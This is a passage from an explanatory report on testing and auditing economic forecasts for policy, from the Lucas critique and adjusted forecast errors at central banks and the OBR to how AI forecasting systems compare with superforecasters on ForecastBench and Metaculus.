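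*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) describes a way to compare policies without committing to a complete model of the economy. It starts from policy surprises, which are interest-rate changes that people did not expect from the central bank's usual behaviour. Economists have measured what happens after many of these surprises. An older method adds a new surprise in every period to keep interest rates on the proposed path, but people would notice a run of surprises in the same direction. McKay and Wolf instead combine several kinds of surprise at the start, so that people expect the whole path.

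Suppose a central bank is considering setting its rate one point higher this year and half a point higher next year. It has measured the effects of two past surprise increases. The first raised the rate by one point for a single year and lowered that year's inflation by 0.2 points. The second raised it by one point for two years, which people knew from the start, and lowered first-year inflation by 0.6 points. Adding half of each increase gives the proposed path, so the policy should lower this year's inflation by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 points. The older method would instead combine the one-year surprise this year with a second one, half as large, next year. It would forecast a drop of only 0.2 points this year, because it assumes that nobody expects next year's increase.

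Halving and adding like this works only if effects are proportional to the size of the surprise. The method also assumes that people care about the expected path of interest rates and not the reasons for it. That assumption would fail if firms took a rate rise as a hint that the central bank knew something they didn't. McKay and Wolf say their method is poorly suited to changes in the inflation target. The same problem would rule out using it for the plan to hold unemployment at 3%, which moves inflation far from its old average.

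The method is also limited by evidence, because matching any policy path exactly takes as many different policy surprises as the path has periods, and researchers have only a few. McKay and Wolf used two, one brief and one gradual, and looked for the mix that came closest to each policy. For the economic shock they studied, the match was close for several policies but poor for a fixed interest rate.

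Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, find that most of the measured surprises were short-lived, so estimating the effects of lasting changes requires a structural model. In two of their three applications, the need for a model made little difference. The third examined the options for monetary policy after the summer of 2021, when inflation was taking off. In standard models, the central bank could have lowered inflation quickly by steering expectations of future interest rates, with little or no short-run loss of output. In a model where the firms setting prices give less weight to the distant future, the same strategy achieved very little. Both kinds of model matched the evidence on short-lived changes, so, as in the Phillips curve example, the data allowed very different answers depending on how people were assumed to form expectations.

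For small policy changes, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) defends its method with a simpler argument from the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha. If a change is modest enough, the public will take a long time to realise that policy has changed, and old relationships should hold in the meantime. This is plausible when an interest rate is a quarter of a point higher than usual for a few months, but not when a government announces a new policy on television.

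### AI models trained on the past

Machine-learning models have far more data and more flexible equations than the models Lucas criticised, but their data still come from past policies. *Predictive economics* (2025), which broadly favours using them, warns that models that ignore the structure of the economy may fail when policy changes, particularly if people adapt strategically. A forest of decision trees, like the one the European Central Bank uses, has a further limitation because it builds its forecasts from past outcomes. If trained on the twenty years in the example, it could not forecast inflation above 2.5% unless its designers had it predict changes in inflation instead of levels.

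Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained neural networks on simulated economies under one policy rule and tested them under another. In one economy, the networks' errors were below 0.1 under the old rule, but a transformer's error rose to 2.9 when the government switched to higher and more persistent spending. In another, the central bank doubled its response to inflation, and the error was only about 0.2. Xu attributes the difference to the spending rule moving the economy into conditions absent from the training data, while the stronger response to inflation kept the economy closer to its average.

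Training the transformer on simulated data from many policy rules cut the error from 2.9 to 0.3. However, the test rule fell within the range of the training rules, so this doesn't show that a network can handle an unfamiliar policy. Xu proposes a stricter test that leaves one policy regime out of training entirely, but has not yet run it. The extra data came from a DSGE model, so in real use a network would also reproduce any errors in that model about how people adapt.

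The experiment by arpitrage and Imas comes nearer to the stricter test. They trained a transformer on a simulated economy, then tested it on settings that were not in its training data. It generally predicted the direction of a shock's first effects correctly and their size roughly, but it also forecast swings that didn't happen. They conclude that such models weaken the critique for nearby policy changes but don't eliminate it. This version received the economy's true parameters and shocks as inputs, which no government has. A later version used only observable data and still beat a standard statistical method, but that comparison measured forecast errors, not responses to policy.

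Language models have a better defence against the Lucas critique than any of these, because they can take a description of the new policy as input. *General Social Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents can interpret a policy in context, reason about its implications and adapt their responses, so the critique applies to them less, "if at all". *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) makes a similar case. A model trained on text may have learned something about how people adapt, as well as what they did under past policies. If it is told that a government will hold unemployment at 3% permanently, it could well predict that people will stop expecting 2% inflation, which the fitted Phillips curve can't do.

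Officials would also need to know how fast expectations will change. If people revise them by only half of last year's error, inflation in the third year is 4% instead of 5%, and a general knowledge of economic history is consistent with either figure. *General Social Agents* also acknowledges that its approach depends on finding stable relationships in human behaviour, which is what Lucas doubted. The agents predicted the results of new experiments on people much better after the researchers had tuned them on related ones. This is evidence of transfer between settings, but an experiment may not show how people behave after living with a policy for years.

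### Checks to run before relying on a model

Past changes of policy offer the most direct test. An evaluator can fit the model to data from before the change, enter the policy that followed, and forecast several years ahead without using the inflation that actually occurred. In the Phillips curve example, this shows errors of zero, one and two percentage points in the first three years. Correcting the forecasts each year with actual inflation would hide the growing gap. The evaluator should check the size of the errors in percentage points as well as correlations. After 1979, quarter-ahead output predictions from Estrella and Fuhrer's backward-looking model had a 0.94 correlation with the outcomes, even though they were off by a fairly constant amount.

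A single policy change in one country is weak evidence, so a better test uses many countries and withholds each new policy regime in turn. BISTRO's training data covers dozens of economies, so it must include many policy changes. But its developers would have to retrain the model without the withheld years, because otherwise it would already have been trained on the outcomes. Excluding a period such as the 1970s is much harder with a language model, because its training text includes accounts of it.

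Rudebusch's simulations suggest a way to measure how reliable a pass is. The evaluator creates artificial data in which people's behaviour changes enough to reverse the policy decision, then counts how often the test detects the change. If it detects only one such change in ten, a pass is weak evidence that the model still holds.

When a policy has no precedent to test against, the evaluator can still list the levels of inflation, unemployment and debt it would produce and check whether the training data contain anything like them. Asking for the forecast under several assumptions about expectations also helps. If third-year inflation is 3% under one assumption and 5% under another, officials need to see both figures.

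Lucas's tax credit example is a good test for a language model. The evaluator describes the same credit twice, once as permanent and once as ending in a year, and each time asks how much firms will invest this year. The model should predict more investment under the temporary credit. If it gives the same answer to both, it is probably not accounting for firms' expectations, though a correct answer may only repeat the textbook example.

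Finally, the forecast should state what the public will know about the policy. Lucas thought that outsiders could predict how people would react only if they and the public understood the government's actions in the same way. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". If a ministry plans to keep a policy quiet, it should expect a much wider range of possible outcomes.

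## Auditing forecasts that policymakers acted on

For decades, central banks and finance ministries have published forecasts, acted on them and compared them with the outcomes. This record is weaker evidence of whether a model can guide policy than its length suggests, because each forecast error (the gap between forecast and outcome) mixes the forecaster's mistakes with the effects of whatever the government did in response.

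### The thermostat problem

In 2003 the economist Milton Friedman compared a central bank to a thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature stays the same. Someone who compared the fuel bills with the indoor temperature would find no connection, and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

Suppose a central bank wants 2% inflation, each one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by 0.5 points, and staff forecast perfectly what inflation would be if the bank left rates unchanged. When they forecast 4%, the bank raises rates by four points. When they forecast 3%, it raises them by two, and when they forecast 1%, it cuts them by two. Inflation is therefore 2% every year. In the data, interest rates seem to have no effect on inflation. The staff forecasts miss actual inflation by up to two points, while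 a forecast of 2% every year would have matched it exactly.

The record is even more misleading if a central bank does only half of what is needed to bring inflation down to its 2% target. Suppose it raises rates by two points when staff forecast 4% inflation, and inflation comes out at 3%. When staff forecast 3%, it raises rates by one point, and inflation comes out at 2.5%. Inflation is then highest after the largest rate rises, so the rises appear to cause inflation.

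No central bank has perfect forecasts, so an auditor can examine the times when inflation missed the target. If the bank offsets everything its staff can foresee, only surprises will cause misses. If something known when the bank set policy, such as the price of oil, predicts the later misses, there was a fault in the forecast or in how the committee used it.

### Adjusting an error for the policy

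Suppose a central bank's staff forecast 4% inflation if the bank holds interest rates. The bank instead raises them by two points, and inflation turns out to be 3.4%, so the forecast looks 0.6 points too high. But in the staff's model, each one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by 0.5 points, so they would have forecast 3% for a two-point rise. Inflation was 0.4 points above that, so the forecast looks too low.

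The adjusted error is a fairer measure, since it compares the outcome with a forecast for the policy the bank chose. But the 0.5 comes from the model under audit, and the result depends on it heavily:

| Effect of each one-point rise | Forecast for a two-point rise | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 points | 3.6% | −0.2 |
| −0.3 points | 3.4% | 0 |
| −0.5 points | 3.0% | +0.4 |
| −0.8 points | 2.4% | +1.0 |

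Inflation may have been heading for 4.4%, and the rate rise worked as the model predicted. Or it may have been heading for 4%, as forecast, and each percentage point of the rate rise lowered inflation by only 0.3 points. A single outcome can't show which explanation is right. If staff can choose their estimate of the effect after seeing the outcome, they can pick 0.3 and reduce the forecast error to zero, so they should record the estimate along with the forecast. An auditor can then repeat the calculation with estimates from outside the bank and report the range of errors.

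An auditor can learn more from a series of decisions than from one. If the true effect is 0.3 and the model uses 0.5, the adjusted error is 0.2 points after a one-point rise, 0.4 after a two-point rise and 0.6 after a three-point rise. Errors that grow with the size of the policy change suggest that the model has the wrong effect size. But central banks also raise rates further when inflation is unexpectedly high during the year, which produces the same pattern. An auditor can reduce this problem by using the policy the government had planned at the time of the forecast, since later surprises can't have affected that plan.

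### Whether forecasters underestimated austerity

The best-known audit of this kind concerns the spending cuts and tax rises that many European governments announced in 2010. Growth was then weaker than expected in several of these countries. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, asked whether forecasters at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where both worked, had underestimated how much these measures would reduce output. The fiscal multiplier is the fall in output for each euro of cuts or tax rises.

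Blanchard and Leigh used the IMF's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies to compare each country's planned budget tightening with the error in its growth forecast for 2010 and 2011 together. For each extra 1% of GDP in planned tightening, output came out about 1.1% lower than forecast. The plans accounted for about half of the variation in the errors. If the IMF had used the right multiplier, countries that planned more tightening should have had no worse errors than the rest.

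Governments might have tightened more than they had planned, which would have made a correct multiplier look too small. But each extra point of planned tightening led to 1.06 points of actual tightening, so this explains very little. More seriously, the countries with the worst debt problems may have planned the most austerity. Forecasters who underestimated the debt crisis would then seem to have underestimated the harm austerity did to growth. Blanchard and Leigh controlled for public debt, the cost of insuring against a government default and the health of the banks, all as known in early 2010, and the result barely changed. They argued against controlling for later rises in borrowing costs, because austerity could have caused those rises by slowing growth.

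According to VoxEU's *Update Blanchard's and Leigh's estimates growth forecast errors and fiscal multipliers*, OECD researchers suggested that Blanchard and Leigh's result depended on Greece, and that a bigger mistake was to assume the euro crisis would fade and governments' borrowing costs would fall. When Blanchard and Leigh left out both Greece and Germany, the figure fell from 1.1 to 0.8 but remained statistically significant, which largely answers the objection about Greece. The objection about borrowing costs remains unsettled, because the price of default insurance in early 2010 doesn't show what forecasters assumed would happen next.

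The result is also specific to its period. Blanchard and Leigh found almost no relationship in forecasts from 1997 to 2008, and none in a small group of emerging economies. VoxEU's update with data up to 2015 found coefficients close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15. Forecasters may have learned from their mistake, or austerity may have become less damaging. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only the gap between the true multiplier and the one forecasters assumed.

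Blanchard and Leigh had to guess what multiplier forecasters had assumed to get from the gap to the true multiplier. They thought it was about 0.5, which put the true multiplier well above 1. Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues (2018), in *What did forecasters learn during the European sovereign debt crisis*, recovered the assumption from published figures. When a country's deficit was too large under European Union rules, the European Commission published its regular forecast, based on policies already in law, and a second forecast that included the extra austerity it recommended. Comparing the two reveals the multiplier the Commission had used.

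The multiplier the Commission's forecasters assumed was surprisingly small, averaging about a quarter between 2009 and 2011 and close to zero in the five forecasts from the first half of 2010. It rose to about two-thirds between 2012 and 2015, so the forecasters evidently learned. Because the early assumptions were so low, Górnicka and colleagues conclude that the true multiplier stayed below 1. For example, an underestimate of 0.7 implies a true multiplier of 1.2 if forecasters had assumed 0.5, but only 0.95 if they had assumed 0.25. The IMF may have made different assumptions, but the Commission's are much better evidence than a guess.

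Both sides agree that forecasters underestimated the effect of austerity early in the crisis, but they disagree about how large it was. If the IMF had also published a forecast for each country that assumed no cuts, much of this argument would have been unnecessary. Blanchard and Leigh point out that even agreement on the multiplier would not show whether austerity was a mistake, since governments also had to consider their debts.

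### Forecasts that assume an unlikely interest rate

Central bank staff often have to forecast inflation for a path of interest rates that they don't expect. They may assume unchanged rates, for example, because they don't want to predict what their own committee will do. *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts* (Faust and Wright, 2006) presents a way to test such forecasts.

The usual test of a forecaster is whether anything known at the time predicts the errors. If forecasts made when unemployment was low always turned out too low, the forecaster was failing to use available information, and economists call the forecasts inefficient. This test can be unfair when a forecast assumes unchanged interest rates, because if rates are clearly about to rise, everyone can see that the forecast will probably be too high.

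Faust and Wright therefore add a term for the unlikely assumption. In simplified form,

forecast − outcome = *γ* × (information known at the time) + *β* × (assumed rate − expected rate) + surprise.

An efficient forecast has a *γ* of zero. In the earlier example, suppose everyone had expected the two-point rise. The assumed rate was then two points below the expected rate, and with a *β* of −0.5 this accounts for an error of +1.0. Subtracting that from the actual gap of 4 − 3.4 = 0.6 leaves −0.4, the same adjusted error as before with the sign reversed. Faust and Wright's method is better because it estimates *β* from the record of forecasts and outcomes, so the auditor doesn't have to accept the model's own figure.

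They still need to know what interest rate the bank expected. One version of the test takes it from financial markets, which assumes that the bank and investors expected the same rate. The other uses the rates the bank later set, but keeps only the part of the change that was predictable at the time of the forecast.

Faust and Wright applied both versions of the test to 85 forecasts by Federal Reserve staff from 1988 to 1999 and 22 Bank of England forecasts from 1998 to 2003. Ignoring the interest-rate assumption could be badly misleading. For US inflation, the ordinary test suggested that a simple correction would have removed 15% to 26% of the squared error, depending on the forecast horizon. When the test allowed for the interest rates that markets expected, the figure was 3% or less. Yet the statistical evidence that the forecasts were inefficient often became stronger, because the test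 had removed some of the noise. The forecasts were probably inefficient, but by too little to matter much.

Without the assumption about markets, Faust and Wright found only limited evidence against the Federal Reserve's forecasts and none against the Bank of England's. With 22 forecasts, this is only weak evidence that the forecasts were efficient. In the journal version, Faust and Wright (2008) warn that inefficiency can go undetected for longer when central banks publish conditional forecasts instead of unconditional ones. The test can also miss an error about the effect of policy. If staff believe that raising rates by one percentage point lowers inflation by 0.5 points, but the true effect is 0.3, the estimate of *β* can absorb the difference and the forecasts pass.

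An auditor can sometimes see without any statistics that a forecast conflicts with its stated assumptions. Faust and Wright note that the Bank of England's forecasts assumed constant interest rates, yet tended to show inflation returning to its target within two years. Taken literally, these forecasts implied that the Bank never expected to need to change rates, although it changed them often. Either the forecasts didn't follow from the stated assumption, or staff had adjusted something else to bring inflation back to the target.

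### The Bank of England's audit of itself

The same difficulty came up again after a much larger forecasting error. In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4%. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and published it as *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024). The review made 12 recommendations.

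Bernanke found that the Bank's accuracy had declined about as much as that of other major central banks. He criticised its forecasting systems and recommended giving less prominence to the central forecast, which assumes interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. He also wanted more scenarios and an end to the "fan chart", which showed a widening range of possible outcomes. Most importantly for auditing, he recommended that staff regularly explain large errors, especially those not caused by surprises in the assumed conditions, such as energy prices.

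The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is the first result of that recommendation. Staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that followed, because the original had assumed gas prices that turned out to be 77% too low by the third quarter of 2022. This correction removed about 4 points of the 8.2-point error, and other global factors explained most of the rest. Interest rates also rose further than the forecast had assumed. Adjusting for this policy difference makes the forecast look worse, because inflation would have been even higher if rates had followed the assumed path.

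In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, thinks it odd to call such a forecast a failure, and compares doing so to marking this week's homework with last week's answers. He has a point, since nobody at the Bank could have been expected to foresee the invasion of Ukraine. But the energy rerun used a model that the Bank had since improved in light of the crisis, so it shows that today's model can account for half of the error, not that the 2021 model would have been right if staff had known energy prices.

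The Bank also says that energy doesn't explain all of its errors. After 2022, its forecasts for inflation two and three years ahead were repeatedly too low, partly because wages grew faster than expected. To look for the causes of its errors, staff applied Blanchard and Leigh's method to forecasts from 2011 to 2024, comparing errors in one variable with forecast movements in another. The results suggest that the Bank had underestimated how much wage growth raises inflation and how strongly and quickly interest rates lower it. The second finding affects adjusted errors such as the one in the earlier example, which would double from 0.4 to 0.8 if each one-point rise in rates lowered inflation by 0.7 points instead of 0.5. The Bank warns that the staff's results are sensitive to the choice of period and may reflect some third factor.

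Auditors can also compare the forecasts with simpler ones made at the same time. The typical error in the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. But over the whole decade, a model that used only past inflation had one-year errors about 20% larger than the Bank's, and outside forecasters did slightly worse than the Bank. At two and three years, the Bank had no real advantage over either. The comparison is useful because the same shocks and policy affected every forecast, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the forecasters made.

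The Bank has changed its forecasts as well as its evaluations. Its published forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but is now a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable. It has also released the data and code behind its evaluation, and the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) includes simulations of different interest-rate policies. In April 2026, amid great uncertainty about the world economy, the Bank published three scenarios with no central forecast.

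Taylor worries about both the older practice of basing forecasts on market interest rates and the newer one of publishing scenarios. He argues that market rates have predicted the Bank's decisions poorly for twenty years, partly because investors demand extra compensation for risk. Recent forecasts had therefore assumed rates high enough to push inflation below 2%, yet still showed it ending up close to 2%. Forecasters could reconcile the two only by assuming extra demand, which never arrived. Faust and Wright had noticed much the same fault twenty years earlier. Taylor also says that scenarios can't replace a view of what is most likely. They are harder to audit too, since a bank that publishes three paths without probabilities can nearly always point to one that was close.

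Outside reactions to Bernanke's review were mixed. In responses collected by Aikman and Barwell in *The Bernanke Review*, the economist Robert Wood calls Bernanke's review a huge missed opportunity, and Tomasz Wieladek warns that guidance based on scenarios may make investors demand more compensation for risk.

### Whether policymakers improve on the staff forecast

Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee see the staff forecast before making their own. In 2008, Christina and David Romer tested whether the members' changes helped. They estimated how much weight each forecast should get in the best prediction of the outcome. They concluded that someone who had the staff forecast would gain almost nothing from the committee's, and that the members' attempts to add information were counterproductive.

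*How Good Are FOMC Forecasts?* (Franses et al.) calls this assessment controversial. *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) finds that policymakers have improved on the staff forecasts in more recent years, particularly when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent also questioned whether the comparison was fair. They argued that the committee may have been describing a bad case it wanted to guard against, rather than trying to make the most accurate forecast.

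The committee's and the staff's forecasts may also assume different policies. Each committee member forecasts the economy under the policy they think appropriate, while the staff make their own assumption about rates. Suppose the staff forecast 4% inflation if rates stay the same, and the committee, which intends to raise rates by two points, forecasts 3%. If inflation turns out to be 3.4%, the committee is off by 0.4 points and the staff by 0.6. The committee looks more accurate, but it may have used the same model and known its own plans. A fair test would ask both to forecast inflation under the same interest rates.

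### When a forecast revision moves the budget

In Britain, a forecast can change tax and spending almost automatically. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent public body, forecasts the government's finances and judges whether ministers are on course to meet their own fiscal rules. One rule requires tax revenue to cover day-to-day spending by a set year. Headroom is the margin by which the OBR expects the government to meet that rule.

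In October 2024 the OBR put the headroom at £9.9 billion for 2029–30. By March 2025, before any new policies, higher interest costs and weaker growth had turned it into a £4.1 billion shortfall. The change was about 0.4% of GDP, far less than the usual error in forecasts of government borrowing five years ahead. Ministers nevertheless announced enough savings to restore the headroom to £9.9 billion, including cuts to disability and sickness benefits. They dropped much of the benefit cuts a few months later.

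Someone who saw only the two final forecasts would find a margin of £9.9 billion in both and conclude that nothing had happened, although a £14 billion revision had led to £14 billion of new measures. An auditor needs the forecast from before ministers responded, which the OBR publishes separately. Because the margin was small, ministers also had a strong interest in which forecast they received.

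The November 2025 budget raised taxes by about £26 billion a year by 2029–30 and increased the headroom to about £22 billion. The government also decided that the OBR should assess the fiscal rules only once a year, so that a spring revision would no longer require an immediate response. Both changes make policy less sensitive to small revisions, but they do not make the forecasts more accurate.

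The OBR audits its own forecasts every year and separates the effects of later policy changes from other errors. It has to estimate those effects itself, so its adjusted errors have the same weakness as the 0.5 in the inflation example. By law it must also base its forecasts on the government's stated policies and may not examine alternatives. For years this meant assuming that fuel duty would rise with inflation, which few people believed because governments had cancelled the rise at successive budgets since 2011. This assumption could make the forecast of fuel revenue too high every time, even if the OBR was right about traffic and fuel use.

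### Scoring only where the conditions came true

An auditor can avoid estimating the effect of a policy change by scoring only forecasts whose conditions roughly came true. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of research teams that began work in December 2020, made this possible by specifying the conditions in advance. In a typical round, every team projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the same four scenarios. Each scenario combined two uncertain factors, such as whether vaccination was high or low and whether a variant was more or less infectious.

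Howerton and colleagues evaluated nearly 1.8 million of these projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (2023). They compared each scenario's assumptions with what later happened, and judged the models mainly on the periods when the scenario matched reality closely. These periods lasted 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant made the assumptions wrong. During these periods, a combination of all the models was more reliable than any single one, and the outcomes fell within its stated ranges about as often as they should have.

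This separates whether the scenario was realistic from whether the models were right about its consequences, which a raw error mixes together. Officials need to know both. A model that is accurate for 22 weeks is of limited use for a decision whose effects take two years, even if there is a good explanation for its later errors.

Selecting cases like this can also make forecasts look better than they are. Suppose a central bank raises rates whenever a shock hits the economy during the year, and otherwise holds them. An auditor who scores the "if rates are held" forecasts only in years when the bank held rates would leave out every year with a shock. The remaining errors would be small, but the auditor could learn little from them about what would have happened if the bank had held rates during a shock, which is what the committee most needed to know. The pandemic projections have a version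 of this problem, since people may have become more careful when infections rose, whatever the scenario assumed.

This kind of audit also does not test the estimated benefit of vaccinating more people, because the auditor can score the projections for only one level of vaccination.

### Using these methods on AI systems

Blanchard and Leigh's method may be the easiest of these to use on an AI system, provided a government makes the same kind of forecast for many places. Suppose a ministry has used a language model to forecast employment in 200 towns, each with a planned budget for job training, and the forecasts are based on £1 million creating 50 jobs. If employment falls short of the forecast by 20 more jobs for every extra £1 million in a town's plans, the true figure is probably nearer 30. The ministry would still have to consider whether the towns that planned to spend more had also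 suffered unexpected setbacks, such as factory closures.

The ministry can find out what the model assumes about the training by asking for two forecasts for each town, one with the training and one without. Górnicka and colleagues could make this kind of comparison only because the Commission happened to publish forecasts in pairs. An AI system can produce a second forecast with little extra effort, and the ministry can store both with the date, the exact model version, the instructions and the assumed conditions.

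Rerunning an old forecast with the conditions that actually occurred is harder than it sounds. The Bank of England could put actual energy prices into an economic model that specifies how they affect inflation. But a language model given the information that interest rates rose to 5.25%, as they did in Britain in 2023, may treat the rise as evidence of high inflation and raise its inflation forecast when it should lower it. A model trained on past statistics can make the same mistake. In the inflation example, such a model might raise its forecast from 4% to 5% after the two-point rise in interest rates. The adjusted error would then be 1.6 points, and in the wrong direction. Before rerunning a forecast, an auditor should check that the model lowers its inflation forecast when a higher interest rate is described as imposed for no economic reason.

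Faust and Wright's test is harder to apply to AI forecasts because it needs a long series of forecasts made in roughly the same way. Their 85 American forecasts covered eleven years, and 22 British ones were too few. Suppliers replace AI models far more often than every eleven years, and each new version may use information differently. A single version could produce enough forecasts for the test at a ministry that makes hundreds of local forecasts, but not at a central bank that makes four national forecasts a year.

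Bernanke's distinction between errors caused by unexpected conditions and errors caused by the model is as useful for AI as for a central bank, as long as officials decide beforehand which conditions count. This matters because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any miss. If officials list only energy prices and interest rates, a later explanation based on consumer confidence doesn't excuse the error. They should also set how far a condition may drift before the forecast no longer counts, such as a quarter of a point on interest rates, and the auditor should publish the number of forecasts excluded for this reason next to the score.

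## Testing AI forecasters on events with known outcomes

Suppliers replace AI models too often for any one model to build up a long forecasting record like that of central bank staff. Researchers get around this by asking a model hundreds of short-term questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, and scoring the answers over the following weeks or months. In a live test, the model answers before the outcomes are known, so it can't have seen them. By late 2026, the best AI systems were doing about as well on live tests as very good human forecasters.

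### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", generated by a program from economic statistics, share prices and similar data. The other half are "market questions", which more often concern one-off events and come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Systems may search the web and combine several models. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

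The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. It found no statistically clear difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system now ranked above them on market questions too. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap like the one between them about 41% of the time, compared with about 15% for the other systems. The lack of a clear difference does not show that the AI systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

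Metaculus, a forecasting site, has professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same months, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the closest finish so far:

| Season | Bots' score minus professionals' score, per question |
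|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The points are 100 times the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is like giving the actual outcome a 61% probability instead of 50%, and a gap of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1%. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus could practically rule out luck as the reason for the professionals' lead (p = 0.00001). In summer 2026, two equally good teams would have finished at least 0.26 points apart 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly plus or minus six points, so either team could still be somewhat better.

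Only the best few systems have caught up with professional forecasters. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A ministry that buys a forecasting system therefore can't assume it is getting one of those few.

Some human forecasters have also changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his new view fits the Metaculus results.

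### Old human scores and copied prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human scores date from July 2024, and the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts. They also worked largely alone, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

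An old human score may still be accurate, since people don't improve as fast as language models. The small number of questions seems a bigger weakness. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts, and that only 57 of the market questions in it have resolved. The AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a correction for difficulty. On Metaculus, professionals answer the same questions as the bots each season, so the human scores are recent and need no such correction. Metaculus also finds almost no gap. But it forms its teams only when it analyses the results, so its test may also miss the benefits of real teamwork. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence for its side, but that lead has since disappeared.

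Copying is harder to dismiss. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw. Dominus worked out what a forecaster would earn by copying. ForecastBench compares each forecast's squared error with that of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 60%, the forecast is 80% and the event happens, the errors are 0.16 and 0.04, and the forecaster gets credit for the difference of 0.12. Dominus converts the results to an index on which higher is better:

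| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | about 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple AI forecasters, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same AI forecasters, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The simple AI forecasters did barely better than guessing when they weren't given the market price, and worse than the price itself when they were. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. But other people had already singled out Cassi and the superforecasters, so it is fair to test those two separately, and both then beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Cassi therefore probably improves on the market price, although most of its rivals start with that price and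 produce a less accurate forecast.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying those prices doesn't give AI an unfair advantage over them. Copying matters more to a government, which often asks about things that nobody is betting on. A ministry can test for copying by giving a system the same questions with and without market prices, and blocking betting sites from its searches when the prices are withheld.

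Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A central bank would learn little from a system like this, because the bank can look up market prices itself, and those prices partly reflect traders' guesses about what the bank will do.

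Good Judgment says that its superforecasters beat the market on interest-rate decisions. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. One correct forecast is weak evidence for that claim. If the market was at 92%, the difference in Brier score was only 0.0064, and someone who always rounds up to 100% will score better than the market until the first surprise.

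### A central bank's own live test

The Czech National Bank has been comparing a machine-learning model with its economists since 2023. Both estimate the current quarter's GDP growth on the same day from the same data, including weekly electricity consumption and lorry traffic. The economists can use all the bank's models and their own judgement. The machine-learning model is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, similar to the European Central Bank's, and nobody adjusts its estimates. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the model's was 0.22, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). The bank's governor presented the comparison in a lecture, the Czech National Bank's *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, and expects the model to outperform the economists soon.

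This was a live test, so the model couldn't have known the outcomes. But the comparison covers at most about 15 quarters, far too few to tell 0.21 from 0.22. It would also help to know the error of a naive forecast, such as one that repeats last quarter's growth rate. Even so, the result is a good reason to use the model for this job, and the economists could spend the time saved on questions it can't answer.

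One such question is what effect a policy would have. The model estimates current growth from data that growth has already affected. For example, factories use more electricity when they produce more, so high electricity use is a good sign of growth, but a government can't raise GDP just by using more electricity in its offices. To forecast how a tax cut would affect GDP in two years, the model can't rely on electricity figures for that quarter, because they don't exist yet. It would need to reflect how households and firms respond to tax cuts.

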